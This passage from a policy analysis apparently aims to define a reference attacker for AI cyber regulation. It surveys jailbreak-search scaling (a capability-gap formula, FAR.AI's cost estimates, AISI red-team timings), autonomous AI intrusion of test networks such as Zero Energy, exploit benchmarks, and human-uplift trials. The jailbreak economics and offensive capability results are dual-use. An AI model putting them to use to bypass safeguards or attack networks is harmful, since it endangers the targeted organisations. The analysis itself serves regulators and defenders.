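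This objection is a good reason not to rely on restricted access for long, but five months still helps a software company that can patch quickly. It helps a hospital or small utility that takes a year to install updates much less. A drafter can therefore count staged release as a delay, but should not assume that it keeps a capability away from attackers for the whole term of a licence.

### The dispute over distillation

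Restricting access to a model lengthens the lag less if competitors can learn from its answers, a practice called distillation. On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop reported that the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and counted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) across millions of exchanges. Defense One reported in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) that they thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The agencies' advisory lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, according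 to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

China's foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry gave a fuller answer, reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique, said that some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, and offered talks. It called the accusations groundless, but mostly argued that distillation is normal rather than denying that the six companies did it.

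How much distillation shortens the lag is important for defining a reference adversary. The more Chinese developers depend on it, the more American companies could slow the spread of hacking ability by detecting and blocking the queries. GLM-5.3 suggests that distillation is at most part of the explanation. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes its cyber skills to further training, in which the model practised on longer and more varied tasks. This kind of practice doesn't require a stronger model's answers, though Z.ai could have used both. Limiting Mythos Preview to vetted organisations also didn't prevent a comparable open-weight model from appearing within months.

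The drafter can write the list without settling this dispute. A distilled model belongs on the list if attackers can get it, at whatever level of ability testers measure. The dispute matters more for predicting when the next model will have to be added.

### A worked timeline

The dates in this example are invented but fit the measured lags. A US developer trains a model that can do something new, such as breaking into a kind of network that earlier models could not break into.

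| Month | What happens | Attackers who can now use the capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer finishes the model and uses it internally | The developer's own insiders, and anyone able to steal the weights |
| 1 | About 50 vetted organisations get access with fewer safeguards | Insiders at those organisations, and outsiders who take over one of their accounts |
| 3 | The public gets access with full safeguards | Anyone with an account and a working jailbreak |
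| 6 | A Chinese company finishes a comparable model | The Chinese government, and insiders at the company |
| 7 | The Chinese company publishes the weights | Criminal gangs and anyone else who can rent enough computing, without safeguards |
| By 15 | A smaller model with the same capability runs on consumer hardware | Anyone with a good home computer |

The wait for open weights is seven months counting from the model's completion, six from its release to vetted users, and four from its release to the public. Evaluators could report any of these figures for the same events.

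Suppose in month 3 a regulator tests another developer's safeguards against four specialists and grants a licence for one year. If the specialists used the new model through ordinary accounts, the test is out of date by month 7, when real attackers can run an equally good model without safeguards. The regulator could instead give the specialists the best existing model with its safeguards switched off. Testers can arrange this, because CAISI already evaluates US models with many safeguards disabled.

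That stricter test would cover the open-weight models of month 7. It would stop being adequate once someone published the weights of a better model, which could happen a few months later, before the licence expires in month 15. To cover the whole year, the regulator would have to test against a model that nobody has built yet.

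## Estimating what AI adds to the search for jailbreaks

If success at jailbreaking rises predictably with the attacker's ability, a regulator could estimate how much a future model would help attackers. Researchers tested this by having AI models try to jailbreak one another, and found that better models make better attackers. It is much less clear that better models are harder to jailbreak. The work a developer puts into safeguards seems to matter more than the model's ability.

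### Why attackers can buy effort as computing

AI models can search for jailbreaks because attempts cost little and software can grade the results. The attacker's program sends a request, checks whether the answer contains the forbidden help, and tries something else if it doesn't. Unlike a person, the program doesn't get tired, so it can continue for as long as somebody pays for the computing. Franco (2026) tested three of Anthropic's models with a toolkit that runs the attacking model, scores the answers and logs every attempt.

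In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated what an attacker with its tools would have to spend on this kind of search to find a universal jailbreak. It ran several hundred thousand prompts against four frontier models and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyber attacks. For Grok 4.5, it estimated $58 for a jailbreak that worked in every domain tested and $24 for one that worked for cyber attacks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the estimate was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

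These prices are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, adding real expertise produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The prices also come from one set of tools in July 2026, so they don't show what would happen if the attacker got a better model.

### The capability-gap curve

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic measurement of that effect. The researchers tested 22 attacking models against 29 targets, in more than 600 pairings. They first removed the attackers' safeguards with a little extra training so that none would refuse to take part. Each attacker then had up to 25 attempts to make its target comply with each of 50 harmful requests from a standard test set, and one success per request was enough. The researchers tried up to four published attack methods on each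 pair and kept the best result.

They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to law. An attacker's success, averaged over all targets, rose almost linearly with its exam score. Against a given target, success usually followed an S-shaped curve. Attackers much weaker than the target rarely succeeded, success rose steeply as attackers approached the target's ability, and it leveled off near the top once they were much stronger.

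The researchers describe this curve with a formula that uses the capability gap, the attacker's measured ability minus the target's:

log-odds of success = *k* × gap + *b*

gap = log-odds of the attacker's exam score − log-odds of the target's exam score

"Success" is the share of harmful requests with which the attacker gets the model to comply. The log-odds of a proportion *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is zero at 50% and grows without limit as *p* approaches 100%. Converting the exam scores to log-odds makes a rise from 89% to 99% count more than a rise from 20% to 30%, which seems right because the last few questions are usually the hardest.

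The slope *k* sets how quickly success rises as the gap widens in the attacker's favour. The intercept *b* is the log-odds of success when attacker and target are equally able, so a target with better safeguards has a lower *b*. The median values were *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. With these values, an attacker as able as its target succeeds on about 31% of requests, and each one-unit increase in the gap multiplies the odds of success by about 5.6.

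Suppose a target scores 80% on the exam and its safeguards never change. The median values then predict the following:

| Attacker's exam score | Capability gap | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.39 | 4% |
| 62% | −0.90 | 9% |
| 80% | 0 | 31% |
| 90% | 0.81 | 65% |

The best attacker in the study scored 62%. If attackers' scores rose to 90% during the term of a licence, their success against an unchanged model would rise about sevenfold, which illustrates the difficulty with a fixed definition.

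Human red-teamers, by contrast, have roughly constant ability while their targets improve. Panfilov and colleagues assumed a person who would score 89.8% on the exam and forecast that this person would succeed less and less often as models passed that score. They also assumed that people attack in much the same way as the automated methods do, though they concede that people also learn from each jailbreak and reuse what they find elsewhere.

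Some checks support the curve's general shape. A version fitted to one family of open-weight models, Qwen2.5, closely matched results for closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI that were not used to fit it. But all those closed models were more capable than every attacker, so this check covered only the lower end of the curve. On a second set of harmful requests, attackers succeeded more often, but the curve kept its S-shape. More effective attack methods also moved the curve and made it steeper. A regulator could therefore expect attackers to succeed more often as they become more capable relative to the target, but shouldn't write the 31% figure into a rule.

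An attacker's success correlated most strongly with its scores in social-science subjects such as psychology, and less strongly with its scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that persuasion helps, though they note that the correlation doesn't prove this. If they are right, a drafter who ranks models only by hacking ability could overlook the best jailbreaker.

### Targets that don't fit the curve

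The three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 resisted attack much better than the curve predicted, and held up well even against far more capable attackers. Panfilov and colleagues left these four models out when calculating the medians. They suggest that Meta had trained Llama 2 to refuse so readily that it rejected some harmless requests, and had probably trained the Llama 3 model on examples of attacks. Later Llama models followed the general pattern.

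These exceptions matter because the formula uses the target's exam score to estimate how strong its defences are. That worked for most of the models in the study, but the four Llama models show that a developer can make a weak model hard to jailbreak. Doing so may make the model less useful, since Llama 2 also refuses harmless requests.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) casts more doubt on the stand-in. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, another exam, with how well they resisted attacks people devised in a public competition. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The corresponding figure in Panfilov and colleagues' study was 83%, after they excluded the four Llama models.

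Part of the difference may come from the choice of targets. Panfilov and colleagues tested models ranging from one with a billion parameters to OpenAI's o3, and a correlation is easier to find across such a wide range. AISI attributes resistance mostly to the effort developers put into building and testing their defences. FAR.AI's results fit this explanation better, because its jailbreak prices differed by more than a hundredfold among four leading models on sale at the same time. A regulator should therefore not assume that a more capable model will be harder to jailbreak.

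None of this contradicts the other half of the finding, that better models make better attackers. But the strongest attacker in the study was a Qwen2.5 model, now several generations old, so the evidence needs updating. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) used somewhat newer attackers, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that now covers work up to 2026, four such models working autonomously achieved an overall success rate of 97.14%. This supports the idea that stronger reasoning makes a better attacker, but a single overall rate isn't enough to confirm the S-shape or estimate new values for *k* and *b*.

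However, the same survey describes how researchers trained models with only one billion parameters specifically to attack, and these jailbroke much larger models. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that their formula might not account for such specialized attackers, although they noted that attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones. General ability is therefore a reasonable guide to how much a model can help an attacker, unless the model was trained to attack.

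### What more computing buys

An attacker can also keep the same model and use more computing for the search. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) found that attackers' success rose smoothly as they used more computing. This held both for ordinary models and for models that had undergone adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks against it.

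The researchers then compared attackers' and defenders' spending. At every model size they studied, attackers succeeded more often when both sides doubled their computing. To keep their success rate constant, attackers had to increase their spending by a smaller factor than defenders did. As a hypothetical example, if defenders spent ten times as much on training, attackers might need to spend only five times as much to keep up.

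This advantage shrank as models grew. If the trend continued, a large enough model with adversarial training would take more computing to attack than to defend. That is a long extrapolation, because the largest model studied had 14 billion parameters and six of the seven tasks involved classifying text, such as spotting spam. The main attack also required access to the model's internal workings, which attackers of a closed model don't have. The results are evidence that extra computing helps attackers, but weaker evidence of how much it would help them against a frontier model.

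Howe and colleagues also found that larger models weren't reliably harder to attack unless they had safety training, which agrees with AISI's result. The comparison of spending leaves out reuse, which matters in practice. A developer trains a model once, and that training protects every conversation, whereas the attacks in this study were fitted to one example at a time. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it too, which removes much of the developer's advantage.

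### How much harder jailbreaking has become

The curve shows what happens when attackers improve and safeguards stay the same, but the best safeguards have improved a great deal. UK AISI timed its experts as they looked for universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The first system took them 10 minutes, because a publicly known weakness still worked. The second required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as much expert effort. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

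Safeguards have improved unevenly. Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that finding a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were also about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Biological misuse is among the most heavily defended subjects, so the 40-fold increase shows what a determined developer can do but is weak evidence about the average safeguard.

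Experts have since needed hours to find jailbreaks for cyber attacks as well. Digital Today reports that red-teamers got past GPT-5.5's safeguards in about six hours. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent.

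AISI wrote in its December 2025 report that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. That was still true of the systems with published results in July 2026. According to OpenAI's account, relayed by the security company Penligent, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

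FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol later that month and found no universal jailbreak. This is compatible with AISI's result because FAR.AI tested the model after OpenAI's fixes and used an automated toolkit with limited expertise, while AISI used skilled people with extensive inside access. The same model could therefore pass against one reference adversary and fail against another within a few weeks.

In September, OpenAI reported that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains part of the rise. Attacker models wrote the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests and were instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate Astra's training data, which suggests that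 Astra had learned more than how to recognise familiar attacks.

Even a refusal rate of 91.5% might not stop an automated search. If every attempt were independent and had the same chance of success as in these tests, an attacker would need five attempts for a 90% chance of getting past GPT-5.6 Sol and 26 for Astra. A program can easily make 26 attempts. The true number could be far higher, because real attempts aren't independent and the tests leave out the classifiers that OpenAI runs alongside the model. Still, a refusal rate means little without knowing how many attempts an attacker can make.

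OpenAI's second test takes this into account. Attackers adapt to the model's answers over several turns, and the model succeeds only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, against attackers quite different from those in its training. A result in this form is more useful to a rule-writer than a single percentage, because they can look up the result for the number of attempts the reference adversary could make.

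### Using these numbers in a rule

A high success rate on a test set doesn't mean that real attackers are doing much harm. AISI points out that a model can comply with a harmful request and still give an answer that is wrong or that a novice couldn't follow. In 2025, Panfilov and colleagues considered the real-world harm from jailbroken models rather limited. To know how many attacks a jailbreak would make possible, a rule-writer needs other evidence, such as trials with people and records of actual attacks.

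Stronger models lose less of their performance when jailbroken, so each successful jailbreak gives the attacker more as models improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on several of Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost an average of 33.1% of its performance on five benchmarks, while the much stronger Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%. The most effective jailbreak against deployed classifiers barely reduced the models' performance. Earlier research had found that complicated jailbreaks made models less competent, which gave developers some extra protection. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, recommend that developers stop counting on this loss when they argue that a model is safe.

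Success rates from different studies are also hard to compare. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) cites recent work arguing that such rates aren't comparable unless the studies assume the same attacker. For example, the 97.14% for reasoning models and the 8.5% of requests that Astra failed to refuse come from different attackers, targets and requests, so comparing them wouldn't show whether safeguards are improving. A rule that sets a maximum success rate therefore has to specify the test set as well as the attacker.

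AI changes what an expert can do in an hour, so expert hours don't measure a safeguard consistently, although they look like a more natural unit because they resemble the "three months" in a description of a small skilled team. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's red team using a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to a model that had refused them. Counting only the experts' hours in such a test leaves out the computing.

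Comparing the seven hours for biological misuse in 2025 with the six hours for GPT-5.5 in 2026 therefore can't show whether safeguards got weaker, because the subject was different and the experts may have had better tools the second time. FAR.AI's dollar figures avoid some of this problem because they include the cost of the whole search, but they would fall if computing got cheaper or the toolkit improved, even if the safeguards stayed the same.

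A rule could still require safeguards to withstand, say, 40 hours of expert work, but it would have to specify the same AI models and computing limit as the definition of the attacker.

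## Estimating what AI adds to exploit development and network intrusion

AI models can search for exploits much as they search for jailbreaks, because a program can often check immediately whether an attempt worked. But breaking into a company usually takes more than one exploit. The attacker has to find a way in, move from machine to machine, and recover when something fails.

Researchers estimate how much AI adds to exploit development and network intrusion by letting a model attack a test system alone, or by comparing a group of people who have a model with a group who don't. Models working alone can now break into a test network that experts tried to secure, and OpenAI's newest model typically does it for less than $200. A trial with people found little gain, but the participants used chatbots from 2025. Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI agents have since made the user's skill much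 less important.

### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI has measured models' hacking ability since 2023. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Each challenge tests only a few skills, so AISI also built cyber ranges to test whether a model could link dozens of steps.

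One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small company's network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better.

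AISI then tested a later saved version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a range centred on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had failed to finish Cooling Tower. A drafter who lists the attacker's models only by name could miss an improvement of this size, so they should specify versions as well.

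The Last Ones was an easy target. AISI had deliberately left a route through the network, and the model started with access to the network. Nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but couldn't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

Zero Energy is a much harder range that simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The work took five months. AISI followed many standard defensive practices and did not plant a route in, so a model had to find one.

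AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, covers three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes out of twelve are strong evidence, though they don't prove that the model always succeeds. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding twelve times in a row.

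The two Astra models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, a way of working that AISI had not seen in its ranges before. If a model writes new tools during an attack, a definition of the attacker that lists the software they own will be incomplete.

### What the Zero Energy result leaves open

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results apply to an attacker who has the weights or has otherwise bypassed the safeguards, not to someone with an ordinary account. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI told The Guardian that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber requests than earlier models had.

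A configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had planned. They still had no login credentials, but in effect they began as an attacker with a foothold in the network. The result is still reasonably comparable with the one from The Last Ones, where models also started inside the network, but it is little evidence of how often a model could break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range, which would let a regulator match the result to the starting access in its own definition.

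Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching the network and responding. Thesis9 notes that the test therefore can't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but less to navigate. The models had no internet access, which probably made their work harder.

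AISI thinks the models can probably do more than its published results show. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, tokens or different prompts. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that an attacker with a model of that generation would fail.

Nobody has published how long human experts take on Zero Energy. The five months that some news reports contrasted with the model's five hours is how long people spent building the range, not attacking it. Without a time for human attackers, a regulator can't work out how many specialists GPT-6.2 Astra replaces, which it needs to know to update a definition such as "four specialists for three months". The regulator could get that time by hiring four specialists to attack the same range.

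The weakest attacker on RAND's scale, the OC1 amateur, has several days and a budget of up to $1,000. The full budget would pay for five runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median cost, so money hardly limits this kind of attack. The amateur's main obstacle is getting a model that is this capable and has no working safeguards.

### How fast cyber ability grows

Researchers use time horizons to measure the rate of progress, since results from a few ranges don't show it. A time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert rather than the model.

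AISI gives each model a set of self-contained hacking tasks and estimates the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date, which gives a doubling time. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months:

new horizon = old horizon × 2^(*m*/*d*)

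AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025, but by February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin, and AISI couldn't tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

A separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives its estimates as 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. These estimates imply quite different amounts of progress during a one-year licence:

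| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slowest of these rates and to about an hour and a half at the fastest.

The doubling time also lets us roughly convert the access lag into a difference in task length. If open-weight models trail the frontier by five months and the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a criminal gang's open-weight model can handle tasks slightly less than half as long as the best model can.

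These figures are less precise than they look, partly because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have tried those. But leaving out any one model would have moved the February estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it doesn't depend on a single model. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software engineering, a related but broader skill.

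The larger problem is that the tasks have become too easy for the models. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models released at different dates. Even with that limit, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. A regulator can use the doubling times to judge how quickly the attacker's tools were improving up to early 2026, but those times are a poor basis for predicting what an attacker could do in 2027.

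Harder tests take time to make. Zero Energy took five months to build, slightly longer than the February estimate of the doubling time, and two models solved it the first time AISI used it. Designers of such tests have to make them much too hard for the models available when the work begins.

### Exploits for real software

AISI's ranges are artificial, and researchers know the answers to many of its shorter tasks. Having models look for unknown flaws in software that people use provides stronger evidence.

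OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity depends partly on this ability. A model meets the threshold if it can find and write, with no human help, working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many "hardened real-world critical systems". It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal. Hardened systems are those deliberately made difficult to attack.

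On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached this threshold. It paused internal work with the model that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, which included isolated test environments and better protection for the weights. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. By then it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen safeguards. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, announced access for a limited set of organisations first and for all paying ChatGPT subscribers over the following days.

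The evidence for the Critical rating included ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can develop exploits for known flaws. Astra scored 100%. Because these flaws might have appeared in the model's training data, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch. Familiarity may explain part of the drop, although the newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit. The lower score better indicates how the model would handle software it hasn't seen attacked before.

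But even this test understated Astra's ability in one respect, because the model found and used two unreported flaws while attempting it. In separate expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits. These results bear directly on the threshold's first condition. OpenAI obtained its ExploitBench results with the level of access it gives to approved defenders, so the public should not expect the same performance.

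An outside company tested Astra too. Irregular, which specialises in evaluating models' hacking skills, worked with OpenAI and used a set of 226 challenges called FrontierCyber. These involve current software and hardware that anyone can buy, with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The results by predicted difficulty were:

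| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse on Easy challenges than on Medium or Hard ones. People's predictions of difficulty were evidently a poor guide to how well AI models would do, at least below the Elite level. A regulator should therefore be wary of a definition that assumes an attacker can do everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing beyond it.

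Astra found several zero-day flaws during the tests, including in a widely used open-source database system and an up-to-date mobile device. It also took control of a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off a protective layer that would normally have contained the attack.

Irregular's other tests show that Astra improved more at some skills than at others. On longer attacks with many stages, its average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it succeeded at least once in 9 of 10 scenarios. The average matters more if a defender can shut out the attacker after one failure, while the number of scenarios solved at least once matters more if the attacker can try repeatedly. Astra was much better than its predecessor at finding flaws, but apparently no better at staying hidden. In a set of shorter challenges, the success rate for evasion rose only from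 51% to 52%.

Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not successfully attacked fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's Critical rating, but the two companies may have meant different things by "hardened", and the threshold doesn't make clear how strong a target's defences must be. AISI's later results support OpenAI's conclusion, since Zero Energy was a hardened network and both Astra models got through it with only a general goal. A rule that used the word "hardened" would need to describe the target as carefully as it describes the attacker, and in particular say whether anyone is monitoring the target.

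### Whether people gain

None of these tests included a person attempting an attack with a model's help. RAND ran a trial that did for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026). The 157 participants ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds. Half had access to leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI. Participants attempted three chains of tasks, each amounting to a complete attack.

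The researchers found that AI access did not significantly increase the overall rate of completing an attack. On the easiest chain, it raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and technical participants' rate by 5. On the harder chains, nearly everyone failed with or without AI. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but this difference wasn't statistically significant either.

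A statistically insignificant result in a trial of this size doesn't rule out a useful gain. If 80 of the participants were novices, split evenly between the two groups, and 20% finished without AI and 38% with it, the margin of error on that 18-point difference would be about 20 points either way. Chance alone could explain the difference, but the true gain could also be more than 30 points. The near-universal failure on the harder chains is more informative, because a large benefit from AI would have shown up there even with few participants.

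The benefit for novices was greatest on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave novices basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every stage. Safeguards slowed people down. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of this group needed three or more follow-up questions.

Some of the same researchers then gave the challenges to AI agents. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge, each in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. The researchers gave simple instructions that reflected no real knowledge of hacking, and intervened only when a process got stuck. All the models were publicly available.

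Both findings can be right because they describe different tools used in different ways. The trial's participants used models from August 2025 as chatbots. A chatbot can explain a step, but the user still has to carry it out, notice when it has gone wrong, and ask the right question next. The trial therefore measured how much AI improved people's own attempts at hacking. With an agent, the user mainly has to state the goal, so the follow-up measured whether AI could do the hacking for them.

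The models had also improved by April 2026. Eight months of progress at AISI's February rate would roughly triple the length of the tasks they could complete. RAND's follow-up used better models and also ran them as agents, so the results can't show how much of the difference came from each change. Researchers could find out by giving the older models the same agent software.

The follow-up is weaker evidence about novices than its title suggests, because it had no novice participants. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some people may find Claude Code daunting to install, though chatbots can help. A real novice might also choose an unsuitable target, misread the result or get caught. Even so, the follow-up strongly suggests that skill is no longer the main barrier to attacks of this difficulty. A definition of a "novice" attacker should specify whether they have an agent, because having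 one now makes more difference than taking a course in computer security.

The agents also had easy targets, since nobody was defending the systems. The researchers point out that defenders have AI too, an advantage that tests without defenders leave out. They recommend tests with active defenders, but note that these would cost more and that the results would depend on the defenders' skill. A regulator who used such a test would have to define a reference defender as well as a reference adversary.

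Trials with people are also slow. RAND began its trial in September 2025 and published the results on 28 May 2026. By then, publicly available agents could complete attacks that nearly all the participants had failed to complete. Such trials are still the best way to learn what people do with AI, including where they get stuck and when they give up. But if a regulator waited for them before revising the attacker's skill level, the revised level would usually be about a year out of date.

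### The official response to Zero Energy

On the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC responded with Peter Haigh's post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The post is for organisations in general, but it includes the kind of judgement a drafter needs about how far results from a test network apply to real ones.

The NCSC warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). But the NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK companies' networks, especially those that fall short of the government's security standards. It expected such attacks to be detectable, which fits Irregular's flat evasion scores. Detection helps only if somebody responds in time, though, and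 a five-hour attack could begin and end overnight.

The centre advised organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, fix flaws in the rest within hours, and retire systems they can't maintain. It acknowledged that little of this advice was new, and said that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. A week earlier, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had already noticed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, although none of them exploited a new kind of weakness.

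The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027, because AISI has found that they trail the frontier by four to six months. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, so a lag of that length would end between January and March 2027, and an eight-month lag would end in May. Open-weight developers might take longer to match such a large jump. But anyone defining a criminal attacker in December 2026 should plan for one who, by mid-2027, can take over a network like Zero Energy from an initial foothold if nobody is monitoring it.

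## Checking the estimates against attacks that have happened

Tests show what an attacker could do with a model, while records of real attacks show what attackers have tried and how far they got. The US nuclear regulator had hundreds of terrorist attacks to analyse. Someone defining a reference adversary for AI models has far fewer cases, and most of them were reported by companies that sell AI models or security services.

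A definition is too weak if even one attacker in these cases exceeds it. If none does, the definition may still be too weak, because many attacks never become public.

### Why the public record undercounts

A developer can monitor only its own users, and an attacker who runs an open-weight model on rented computers leaves no record with the model's developer. As open-weight models improve, more misuse will probably happen where developers can't see it. If developers of closed models reported fewer cases next year, that would therefore be weak evidence that attacks had become rarer.

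Google has a wider view of attacks than most. The May edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) drew on its Gemini models, its own research, and break-ins investigated by its incident-response firm, Mandiant. But Mandiant learns about a break-in only if the victim calls. Many victims prefer to stay silent, and some never find out that AI was involved.

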